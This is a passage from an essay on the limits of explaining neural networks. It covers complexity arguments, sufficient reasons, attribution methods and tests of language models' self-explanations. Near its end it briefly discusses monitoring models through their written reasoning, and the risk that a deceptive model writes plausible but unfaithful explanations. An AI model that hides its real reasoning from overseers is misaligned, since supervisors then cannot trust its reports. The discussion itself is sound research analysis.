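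In an appendix to the same paper, they make a claim that is harder to accept, that a network has only one ur-explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and that none of these levels is the true one. It argues that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it serves a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. It also distinguishes the internal activity that carries information from what the information is about. A trace records all of the activity but not what the information is about.

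Bushnaq describes an imaginary model that shows why filling in the meanings is difficult. The model represents 1,000 animals, each as a combination of 50 attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of it respond to one animal's combination, for instance to retrieve a fact about elephants, while others respond to a single attribute, such as furriness, to work out that an animal might trouble someone with allergies. The allergy part seems to depend on 1,000 things if researchers describe the activity as a list of animals, and the elephant part seems to depend on 50 if they describe it as a list of attributes. Each description reproduces the activity exactly, so adding them together would count everything twice. Some readers objected that a model like this has no real notion of an elephant, only of its attributes. Bushnaq answered that parts of the model still respond to that particular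 combination, and that anyone who ignores this will find those parts very hard to understand. He suspects that real language models contain many similar cases. If so, the right description varies from part to part, even within one layer.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

The argument over whether a trace counts as an "explanation" is mostly about what the word means. McCluskey, who wrote the network's choice out as a sum, uses it for whatever determines the output, which a trace does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it for the answer to a "why" question, and say that people understand something when they grasp an accurate answer. Neither side thinks a person could understand a language model by reading 140 billion operations, or that those operations leave out some cause of the output. The two sides are also not separate camps, since Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) lists Jaburi and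 Gross on the same team.

The disagreement about whether language models have an engine is factual. Bushnaq expects to find principles that would let a person write a talking program, while his critics expect a heap of special cases. Research could show that either view is wrong. The answer also affects what researchers should do now. If the critics are right, researchers may have no alternative to describing a network's parts in bulk, and most of that work will have to be automated.

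The reader also matters. Someone with unlimited time and memory could use the weights to run the network on any input, compare the results and work out what each internal value responds to. McCluskey is nearly right about that reader, who would lack only facts about the world and about the developers' choices. People can compare and interpret only a tiny fraction of the possible runs, so reading traces faster would not be enough for them.

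## Whether a faithful explanation must be as complex as the model

If nobody can read a language model's traces, people might settle for a short summary of the whole model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such a summary has to be wrong somewhere. She is discussing the usual kind of explanation, a simpler model that developers fit to the outputs of an opaque one. If the simpler model were completely faithful, it "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct cannot trust it or the model.

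Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument about size in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would take less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They think it unlikely that anyone could distil a model that far. If someone did, developers might be able to make the model itself vastly smaller, and might never have needed such a complex system. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

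Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model considerably by picking out its main features. They worry that this leaves out the many unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and they say that risks often arise in these cases.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, had already described explanation as compression that loses information. People can take in only so much, so explanations must leave out a larger share of a model as it grows. All these arguments need a measure of a model's complexity that does not depend on how compactly its developers wrote it.

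### The complexity gap theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function or a string of characters is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. One line of code can print "01" a million times, so that string has low complexity despite its two million characters. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. No general procedure can work out a function's Kolmogorov complexity, but the length of any program that computes the function is an upper limit.

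Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to make Rudin's argument exact. Rao defines an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f and is simple enough for people to interpret. K(f) and K(g) are their complexities. The complexity gap theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is short:

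1. Suppose that g is simpler than f but gives the same output for every input.
2. Then f and g are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. K(f) is therefore no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

Rao requires g to be simpler by some fixed margin, but the proof works without one. The proof is correct and follows almost immediately from the definition, so it doesn't show whether K(f) is large for any real model.

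The theorem is also about the function a model computes, not about its weights. At 32 bits each, the seven numbers in the exclusive-or network take up 224 bits. If we round its outputs to 0 or 1, four bits (0, 1, 1, 0) give its output for every input. The same four bits would describe a network with a billion weights that had learned the same task.

Rudin is right that a completely faithful explanation equals the model as a function, but the explanation can take a very different form. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" matches the rounded network on every input and is far easier to read than the weights. Rudin could answer that people should then use the sentence instead of the network, which fits her proposal that developers build interpretable models to begin with. That may well be good advice, but it doesn't show that the explanation has to be as long as the network.

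### Where the mismatch falls

The gap theorem guarantees only one mismatch between a simpler explanation and the model, and that mismatch may be rare and unimportant. Suppose a bank's model reads a form with 100 yes-or-no boxes. It follows a one-line rule, except that it gives the opposite answer for 1,000 forms that have nothing in common. Even the most compact list of those forms needs about 91,000 bits, so nearly all of the model's complexity lies in the exceptions. Yet the one-line rule disagrees with the model on fewer than one in 10^27 of the possible forms.

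But real applicants don't fill in forms at random. If the 1,000 exceptions were the forms that recent immigrants usually submit, the rule could be wrong about most of those applicants. The theorem gives the same result in this case as in one where nobody ever submits an exceptional form.

LIME, a popular method, explains a model's output by fitting a weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that such a sum can be accurate on average over those inputs and still be wrong for the particular ones it appears to describe.

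Rudin's 10% is less serious than it sounds if the bank can find out which explanations are wrong. For each applicant, it can run both the model and the explanation and see whether they agree, but this cannot show whether they agree for the same reason.

### Copying the outputs and describing the mechanism

A second model can predict a model's outputs quite well from a feature that the original never receives. Rudin's example comes from ProPublica, whose study of the COMPAS risk score came up earlier. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

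Rao's measure of error cannot detect this because it compares only outputs. It gives zero error even for the mistaken account of the exclusive-or network, in which the hidden unit comes on when both inputs are on.

A good explanation can also fail to reproduce any outputs. Someone might explain a telephone directory by saying that it lists people alphabetically, with each person's number next to their name. This is true and useful, but nobody could work out a single number from it. Under Rao's definition it is not an explanation, because it is not a function that turns names into numbers.

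Li's test of obscure facts, described earlier, suggests that language models store a great deal of information that does not compress. Any function that reproduced all of a model's answers would have to contain those facts, so the gap theorem probably rules out a short substitute for a large language model, though it leaves open a short account of how the model stores and retrieves facts. Sarkar makes a related point against the compression argument. Engineers can model many aspects of a fluid's flow with equations that ignore its molecules, and a model's individual weights may likewise be the wrong level of detail for an explanation.

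### Rao's stronger claims

Rao's gap theorem is a modest result on its own. Other theorems in the same paper are meant to show that the mismatch is large, or that it persists on the inputs people care about, but several of them are false as stated.

Rao claims that for a function that gives a random yes or no for each input, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For example, a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes can be filled in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, so the table contains that many bits. The claim applies to every explanation at least 20 bits shorter than the table, give or take a constant.

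Now suppose we store only the first 648,576 answers and, for the remaining 400,000 forms, always give whichever answer is more common among them. This is wrong on at most 200,000 forms, or about 19% of the total, and it saves about 400,000 bits.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. With n boxes, the chance that one particular explanation matches a random function on at least three quarters of the forms is at most about 2^(−0.18 × 2^n). Rao multiplies this by the number of possible explanations, about 2^(2^n − n), and concludes that the product is tiny. For 20 boxes the product is more than 2^850,000, which is useless as an upper limit because no probability can exceed 1. The step works only for explanations shorter than about 0.18 × 2^n bits, or 189,000 bits for 20 boxes.

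Information theory gives the length at which a three-quarters match becomes possible:

(1 − H(1/4)) × 2^n, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(1/4) is about 0.81, so the length is about 0.19 × 2^n, or 198,000 bits for the 20-box form. Random functions are therefore indeed hard to summarize, but the true threshold is about a fifth of the one Rao claims.

Another theorem concerns Lipschitz functions, whose outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Rao claims that for any such function with d input variables, the worst error of a k-bit explanation is at least proportional to L × 2^(−k/d). A function that always outputs 5 is a counterexample. It stays within the limit because its output never changes, and the program "always answer 5" matches it exactly. In the proof, Rao wrongly assumes that a function varies as much as the limit allows.

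The theorem still sets an upper limit on an explanation's length. Anyone can approximate a Lipschitz function by dividing the space of inputs into a grid and storing one value per cell. With ten cells along each side, this takes 100 values for two inputs and 10^100 values for 100 inputs. Rao infers that any reasonably accurate explanation of a model with many inputs must be exponentially long. Some Lipschitz functions do need a description of roughly that length, but a weighted sum of 100 inputs needs only 101 numbers. The theorem doesn't show which kind of function a bank's model resembles.

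Rao also claims that an explanation simpler than the model must have some average error even when certain inputs never occur. Suppose the bank's model gives erratic scores to applicants over 150 years old. An explanation that ignores those scores can be simpler than the model and correct for every applicant the bank will ever have. Rao's proof constructs such a function and treats its existence as a contradiction. But the function differs from the model on the inputs that never occur, so it can be simpler without contradiction. Later in the paper, Rao is more optimistic about explanations for restricted sets of inputs. If inputs with 1,000 measurements lie close to a surface with 10 dimensions, the upper limit on the length of an adequate explanation grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

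These problems matter because Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. The proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows as models become more complex. But the theorem it relies on sets a minimum error that does not grow, and it measures error only at the worst single output. If a model answers yes or no, that error is the same whether the explanation is wrong about one input or half of them. Rao's conclusion therefore holds only if a single mismatch, on any possible input, counts as more than negligible error.

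### A limit that covers single outputs

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take a different approach. They prove that four things cannot all hold together: a task whose correct outputs are complex, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. Their theorem covers models that choose outputs at random according to probabilities, as language models usually do. A completely faithful explanation is one from which a fixed program can calculate those probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Leaving out small terms, the theorem is:

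length of the explanation + log₂(1/Q) ≥ C

Here Q is the probability that the model gives to the correct output, and C is the length of the shortest program that produces this output from the input. Someone with the explanation can calculate every output's probability, and then needs only about log₂(1/Q) more bits to pick out the correct output. The explanation and those extra bits together describe the output, so their combined length cannot be less than C.

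Unlike the gap theorem, this limit applies even to an explanation of the model's behaviour on one input. But it is weak, because a program can simply print the output, so C is never much larger than the output. For a yes-or-no loan decision, that is about one bit plus a constant. For a reply of 100 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 130,000, it is at most about 1,700 bits plus a constant, or two or three lines of text. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a one-paragraph explanation of such a reply is too short.

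Suzuki and Wang observe that the theorem also covers explanations of a model's internals if we count its internal values as part of the output. This could raise the limit a great deal, but only because the explanation would have to reproduce the entire trace, which is more than most people want.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result covers only complete faithfulness, ignores how long a computation takes, and would lose its force if a short program could do the task well. They doubt that one could, because nobody could generate text well enough until large language models arrived. Hinton's remark about pedestrians is the same kind of evidence. It suggests that simple rules would be hard to find, but doesn't show that there are none. Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, which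 is sensible whether or not simple rules exist.

### Weights and training recipes

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the size of an explanation with the size of the file that holds the weights. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) points out that even a compressed version of that file gives only an upper limit on a network's complexity. A network with many weights can be simple if it computes a simple pattern, but not if it has memorised random labels.

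Training changes the complexity of a network's weights but not their number or the size of the uncompressed file that stores them. Networks start with random weights, which have no structure to compress. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) estimated the weights' complexity during training in four networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights. The estimate fell as the networks learned from more data and did better on new examples. In a separate training run, it rose when a network began to overfit, that is, to fit the quirks of its training examples.

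So the idea that a short explanation could let developers shrink a model is not absurd. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. Still, shrinking a model from a terabyte to a kilobyte would make it a billion times smaller, which is very unlikely to be possible given the facts a language model has memorised. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no paragraph could replace such a model.

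Even a big network can have a short description. If the training run is exactly repeatable, anyone with the training data, the code and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training) can regenerate the weights. Given the data, the code and seed completely describe the model, and they may be only a few hundred lines long.

A model's training data can take up much more space than its weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. The 1.4 trillion word-pieces it learned from take up about 2.8 terabytes at two bytes each. Its training recipe is therefore shorter than its weights only for someone who already has the data.

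AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, avoids this complication. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that it used no human data, only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. A complete description of its trained network might therefore fit in a few tens of kilobytes. By Rao's measure, this description has no error and is much shorter than the weights.

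AlphaZero's short training recipe doesn't explain any single move. To find out from the recipe why AlphaZero gave up a bishop, a person would first have to carry out all of its training, and would then have only the weights. Rao says that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function's behaviour. AlphaZero is a clear counterexample, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how much work it takes to run a program.

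Kolmogorov complexity can also overstate how much an explanation needs to cover. *The importance of the observer in science* notes that a random string has the greatest possible complexity, although to a person it looks much like any other jumble. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann proposed "effective complexity", which counts only the regular parts of a description and so comes closer to what an explanation needs to cover. If two networks trained from different seeds disagree about a few meaningless images, a completely faithful explanation of either network must reproduce its answers to those images, even though hardly any reader would miss them if they were left out.

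*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes another measure, for observers with limited computing power. It distinguishes between the structure that such an observer can learn from data and whatever looks random to them. A similar measure for explanations would be more useful than Kolmogorov complexity, though it would not yield a proof as simple as that of the gap theorem.

*Evolving Explanations* (2026) measured directly how the length of an explanation depends on the complexity of what it explains. It used software that searches for formulas to fit data, and tested how rich an explanation in ordinary language had to be before it was faithful to each formula. The correlation with the formula's size was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. But the formulas had only 3 to 17 elements, so a person could have read them without an explanation. The relation might well be much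 stronger over a wider range of sizes.

### Losing the rare cases

The more important part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, which doesn't depend on any theorem, is that a summary will probably leave out whatever is unusual. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. In the example of the 100-box form, the exceptions made up nearly all of the model's complexity, and the one-line rule dropped them first.

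But a summary can keep cases that are rare but dangerous. Developers who fit a simple model by minimising its average error will lose the rare cases, because these contribute little to the average. They could instead count a mistake about a dangerous case as a thousand ordinary mistakes. A medicine leaflet omits nearly all the chemistry but still lists side effects that occur in one patient in 10,000.

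This works only for known dangers. Manufacturers can list a side effect because patients have reported it. Before anyone had stuck a paper label on an apple, a summary of how CLIP recognises fruit would probably not have mentioned labels, and nobody would have noticed the omission. A short explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has no dangerous exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about this, though testing a model on ordinary inputs is also poor evidence.

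### What the argument rules out

No short explanation of a complex function lets people work out its output for every possible input. Large language models almost certainly compute such functions, at least for anyone without their training data. A company that offers a complete account of one in a few pages has left things out, and nobody could comply with a law that required an account both short and complete. Rao suspects that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may come close to requiring this. But in Rao's own summary, the article requires "sufficient transparency" to let people interpret a system's output, which need not mean an error-free explanation.

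The argument doesn't exclude a short account of a model's mechanism, a summary that is right about nearly all the inputs people care about, or a short explanation of one output. Someone whom the bank has turned down filled in only one of the 10^30 possible forms, and doesn't need to know how its model would score the others. However, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that several popular methods for explaining a single output are uninformative unless people already know that the model is simple or stable.

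## How short an explanation of one output can be

Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone under 18 and uses a network with a billion weights to score everyone else. No short summary could reproduce all the adults' scores, but if a 17-year-old asks why the bank refused her, "You are under 18" is a complete answer, because nothing else on her form could have changed the result. Rao's complexity gap theorem doesn't rule out this short answer, because it concerns explanations that must match the model on every input.

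Decision trees give a short reason for every output. A tree that asks each applicant 20 yes-or-no questions, choosing each question based on the answers so far, can have about a million paths. Nobody could memorise them all, but an applicant's 20 answers determine her output. Other models have very short rules but offer no short reason for any single output.

### Two rules for five tests

A lender gives each applicant five tests and approves anyone who passes at least three. One applicant passes all five. Any three of her passes guarantee the approval, so the lender can explain the result exactly by naming three.

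Suppose the lender instead approves anyone who passes an odd number of tests. This rule is just as short, and the applicant still gets the loan. But four of her passes don't guarantee approval, because the fifth result determines whether the total is odd. The exclusive-or network computes the same rule for two inputs.

The table gives her chance of approval as calculated by someone who knows only some of her passes and treats each remaining result as a coin flip.

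| Passes named | At least three passes | Odd number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68.75% | 50% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Computer scientists call a set like the three passes a *sufficient reason*. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define it as a part of the input that fixes the output whatever values the rest of the input takes. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If those two facts are a sufficient reason, the software would have rejected the paper however good its content was. The whole input is always a sufficient reason for its own output, so the question is how small a sufficient reason can be.

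A guarantee that covers every possible completion of the input can require a very long reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports this as a common criticism, and researchers have turned to a weaker guarantee. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) defines a set of inputs as δ-relevant if fixing them and choosing the others at random leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. Under the three-pass rule, two passes are enough at δ = 0.85. Under the odd-number rule, even lowering δ to 0.51 doesn't shorten the reason.

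The probabilities depend on what "at random" means. Wäldchen and colleagues treat each remaining input as an independent coin flip, and the table uses the same assumption. Real applicants who pass three tests probably pass the others more than half the time, so the lender's own records would give different figures. Sufficient reasons also describe only outputs, so two networks that approve the same people by different steps have the same sufficient reasons.

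### When a short reason exists but is hard to find

For some models, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy. Barceló and colleagues show how to do it for a perceptron, a linear model that outputs 1 if its total reaches a threshold. A program ranks the inputs by how much each one pushed towards the actual output, then names them in that order until the output would stay the same whatever values the rest took. The three-pass rule is a perceptron with a weight of 1 for each pass and a threshold of 3. Naming two passes is not enough, because the total would be only 2 if the other three tests were failed. Naming a third guarantees a total of at least 3, so those three passes are a smallest sufficient reason.

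Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for decision trees. The answers along an applicant's path are always a sufficient reason, but not necessarily the smallest. For example, a tree might ask every applicant about income and then about a guarantor, and approve anyone who has a guarantor. The path of an applicant with a guarantor contains two answers, but the guarantor alone is enough for approval. Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree's output has a sufficient reason with at most k inputs is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

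Even checking a proposed reason is hard for a network of several layers. If a form has 100 yes-or-no boxes and the proposed reason names ten of them, there are about 10^27 ways to fill in the other 90, and any one of them might change the output. There are also about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten boxes. Barceló and colleagues classify four questions about a single output as follows. "Fast" means that a method exists whose running time grows only polynomially, and computer scientists believe the other entries have no fast general method.

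| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (probably harder than NP) |
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| How many completions of a partly filled-in form get a yes? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

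Barceló and colleagues propose calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if questions about explaining single outputs are easier to answer for it. This agrees with the common opinion that networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models. It doesn't rank trees against linear models, because the order depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, and on its own it would be a strange one, because a linear model that takes a majority vote of 10,000 inputs would count as highly interpretable even though each of its sufficient reasons names about 5,000 of them.

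Accepting a high probability instead of a guarantee doesn't make the search easier. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a small δ-relevant set exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which they describe as beyond the scope of conventional computing. There are too many sets to try, and calculating the exact probability for even one set is hard.

Sampling can estimate the probability. By their formula, 879 random completions are enough to tell whether a set reaches δ or misses it by more than five percentage points, with at least a two-in-three chance of being right. That number doesn't depend on how many inputs the model has, and more samples make the answer more reliable. But there are too many sets to test each one. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a set much closer in size to the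 smallest one than the trivial answer of naming every input.

One shortcut is to start with the whole input and drop one fact at a time for as long as the guarantee holds. For a tree, this quickly gives a sufficient reason with nothing superfluous, though a smaller one may exist. The shortcut can fail for the probabilistic version, because adding a true fact can lower the probability. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has no debts or has a guarantor, and an applicant has both debts and a guarantor. Three of the four combinations lead to approval, so someone who knew nothing about her would put the chance at 75%. Learning of her debts alone would lower it to 50%, while learning of her guarantor would raise it to 100%. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that, for this reason, even finding a set of facts with nothing superfluous is NP-hard for trees under the probabilistic version.

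A similar question is easier to answer about the model as a whole. Bassan and colleagues average the probability over a fixed data set and prove that naming another input never lowers this average. A program can therefore find a list with no superfluous inputs in polynomial time, even for a network. But the list only shows which inputs usually determine the output, not how they do it. If the listed inputs have to determine the output every time, the list contains all five tests under either of the lender's rules.

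These hardness results all concern worst cases. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people regularly solve problems in practice that are NP-hard in general. They also report that their own heuristic found small relevant sets better than widely used methods did in several image classification tasks.

The results also concern how hard it is to find a reason, rather than how long the reason is. The dispute over opacity tends to overlook the possibility that an output has an explanation only three facts long, but nobody can find it or confirm that it is right.

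### Scores and counterfactuals

Developers often settle for *feature attribution*, which gives every input a score for its contribution to the output. The weights in LIME's sums are one such score. Another popular one is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Wäldchen and colleagues describe an input's Shapley value as the difference the input makes when it joins a group of other inputs, averaged over all the groups it could join.

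The earlier table is enough to work out these scores for the applicant with five passes, if a group's value is how far it raises the chance of approval above 50%:

- Under the three-pass rule, naming her passes one at a time adds 18.75, 18.75, 12.5, 0 and 0 percentage points. Each pass is equally likely to come at any place in the order, so each one scores the average, 10 points.
- Under the odd-number rule, the additions are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50 points. Each pass again scores 10.

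Both rules give the same scores. Under the three-pass rule she could have failed any two tests and still got the loan, but under the odd-number rule she would have been refused if she had failed any single test. Someone who had only the scores could not tell which rule applied.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). It covers methods, such as Shapley values, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. If the class of possible models is even moderately rich, these scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output would respond to a change in an input. The theorems don't show that the scores mislead people about every model. But someone who wants to know what a change would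 do can make the change and run the model again.

A *counterfactual explanation* reports the result of such a test by naming a small change to the input that would have reversed the output. At the journal that Barceló and colleagues imagine, a rejected author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got the paper accepted. Counterfactuals do distinguish the lender's two rules, because the applicant with five passes would lose the loan by failing three tests under one rule and a single test under the other.

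A counterfactual explanation leaves out other changes that would also have worked. Suppose another applicant passes two tests and the lender refuses her. Under the three-pass rule, passing any one of the three tests she failed would be enough, but a lender who names just one doesn't tell her about the other two. Under the odd-number rule, she could also get the loan by failing a test she passed. If the lender told her only to pass one more test, the advice would be correct, but she wouldn't learn how strange the rule is.

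A counterfactual can also describe an impossible change. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" may be true of the model, but no applicant can act on it. Developers can restrict the search to changes that people can make, but the smallest of these may be much larger than the smallest change overall, and may no longer involve the inputs that mattered most.

### Tracing one output inside a language model

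All these explanations refer to a model's inputs, but people rarely learn what they want to know about a language model's output from a list of the words that mattered. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a way to explain one output by the internal steps that led to it, called an *attribution graph*.

They first train a substitute for part of the language model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between word-pieces, and layers that process the information at each word-piece. The substitute replaces the processing layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name. For a particular prompt, the researchers freeze the attention at its values from that run, much as Golden froze the factors in his weighted sums. They add a correction for the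 substitute's errors and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then remove the weak contributions to produce the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and the one that favoured "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, which a list of important words would not have shown.

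The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this was their impression and not a measured success rate. They said even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the method freezes the attention, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The corrections stand for computation that nobody has interpreted, and the substitute might reach the right output by different steps from the model's. So an attribution graph can be short and informative, but it isn't a complete account of how the model produced even one word-piece.

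### What models write about their own answers

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is far easier. The reply will be in ordinary language and as short as the user likes. But a short reply may leave out too much to support the answer, and whatever its length, the reply may not describe what produced the answer.

*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (Zahedzadeh and Bahrak, 2026) tested whether short explanations still support the answer. Seven language models answered 2,590 multiple-choice science questions and explained their answers, then rewrote each explanation under limits that cut its length by 10% to 90%. A much smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, read each question with an explanation and chose an answer. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak masked any answer letters and any text copied from the options so that the explanations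 would not simply give the answer away.

Without an explanation, the small model got 71% of the English questions right. With full explanations, it got between 85% and 91% right, depending on which model had written them. When the explanations were cut by 90%, it still scored above 84% with those from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, but below 75% with those from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1. Some models can evidently fit most of an explanation's useful content into a tenth of its length.

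The results for a Persian translation are harder to interpret. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak say that explanations from every model raised the probability that the small model gave to the right answer. But in their figures, Persian explanations from two of the seven models lowered it, from 73% without an explanation to 72% and 66%. The 73% also looks doubtful. Without an explanation, the small model chose correctly on only 48% of the Persian questions, and whenever it chose wrongly it must have given the right answer a probability of at most one half. Its average could therefore not exceed 74%, and could reach that only if it was certain whenever it was right.

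The experiment measured whether a text helps another model reach the correct answer, not whether the text faithfully describes how the first model reached its own. A model that guessed correctly might score well with a justification that had nothing to do with the guess. A faithful account of a wrong answer would have scored badly.

*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing faithfulness. The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word. They tested 62 models, with 500 million to 72 billion weights, on three sets of questions about common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. Most random insertions sound unnatural, so they kept only the most natural 5%. They used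 20,000 insertions for each set.

A model can pass the simplest version of this test by repeating the whole question, since that mentions every word. Siegel and colleagues therefore compared how often explanations mentioned words that changed an answer with how often they mentioned words that made no difference. A faithful explanation should mention the first kind much more often. By this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family.

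Length accounted for many of the other differences. Half the models had only learned to predict text, and they imitated explanations that people had written. The other half had further training to follow instructions. In two of the three sets of questions, the human-written explanations were shorter than those of the instruction-trained models, and the models that imitated them mentioned fewer words, both relevant and irrelevant to the answer. In the third set, the human-written explanations were longer, and their imitators mentioned more of both. Siegel and colleagues found little evidence that the further training made explanations more faithful at a given model size. Shortening an explanation therefore removes some words that decided the answer along with some irrelevant ones.

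Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect reasons that back each other up. Under the lender's three-pass rule, the applicant with five passes would still be approved if any one result changed, so a test of this kind would count none of her passes as important. They also looked only for the inserted word itself, so an explanation that used a synonym would fail, and one that called the word irrelevant would pass.

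These limits matter for proposals to supervise language models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer, which is useful only if that text reflects what drives the answer. Siegel and colleagues suggest a less encouraging reason for large models' good scores: if a question has one natural solution, a model that solves it well and has learned to write plausible explanations will usually mention the right factors, whether or not it is reporting its own process. But supervisors worry most about cases such as deception, where people would not approve of the model's process and a plausible explanation would differ from a faithful one. Siegel and colleagues propose testing models on tasks where the highest score requires using information that the instructions tell them to ignore, which would give a model a reason to omit the real explanation.

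## How far networks have been reduced to explanations people can read

A language model's explanations of its own answers are hard to check because people usually have no trusted account to compare them with. Researchers who build an explanation from a network's weights can test it more strictly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and his colleagues turned such explanations into mathematical proofs. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network, so comparing proofs of different lengths shows how much the guaranteed accuracy falls as the explanation gets shorter.

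### The largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 small networks, each from a different random seed, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Given 12, 40, 7 and 20, a network should answer 40. Each network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, cut down to a single attention layer. On average, the networks were right about 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

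The researchers studied one network closely and found that it gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Measurements on all 151 networks agreed with this. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets more than 50 billion times as much as 20, but only 3.4 times as much as 39. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since accuracy stayed the same when the researchers removed the part of attention that depends on position.

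A proof in this method has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. The other is an ordinary mathematical argument that any network's accuracy is at least the number the program calculates for it. A proof's length is the number of operations the program performs.

The crudest program runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations and requires no understanding of the network. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Because of this, a network that is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right about sequences that mix them. To cover 12, 40, 7, 20, for example, the proof's program checks sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 20 and 7, 40, 7, 20. This takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95%. With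 the same number of operations, the crudest program would cover less than a thousandth of the sequences.

The shortest proofs also rely on the explanation of how attention works. Attention to a number depends on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last in the sequence. The program can therefore group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case for the group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

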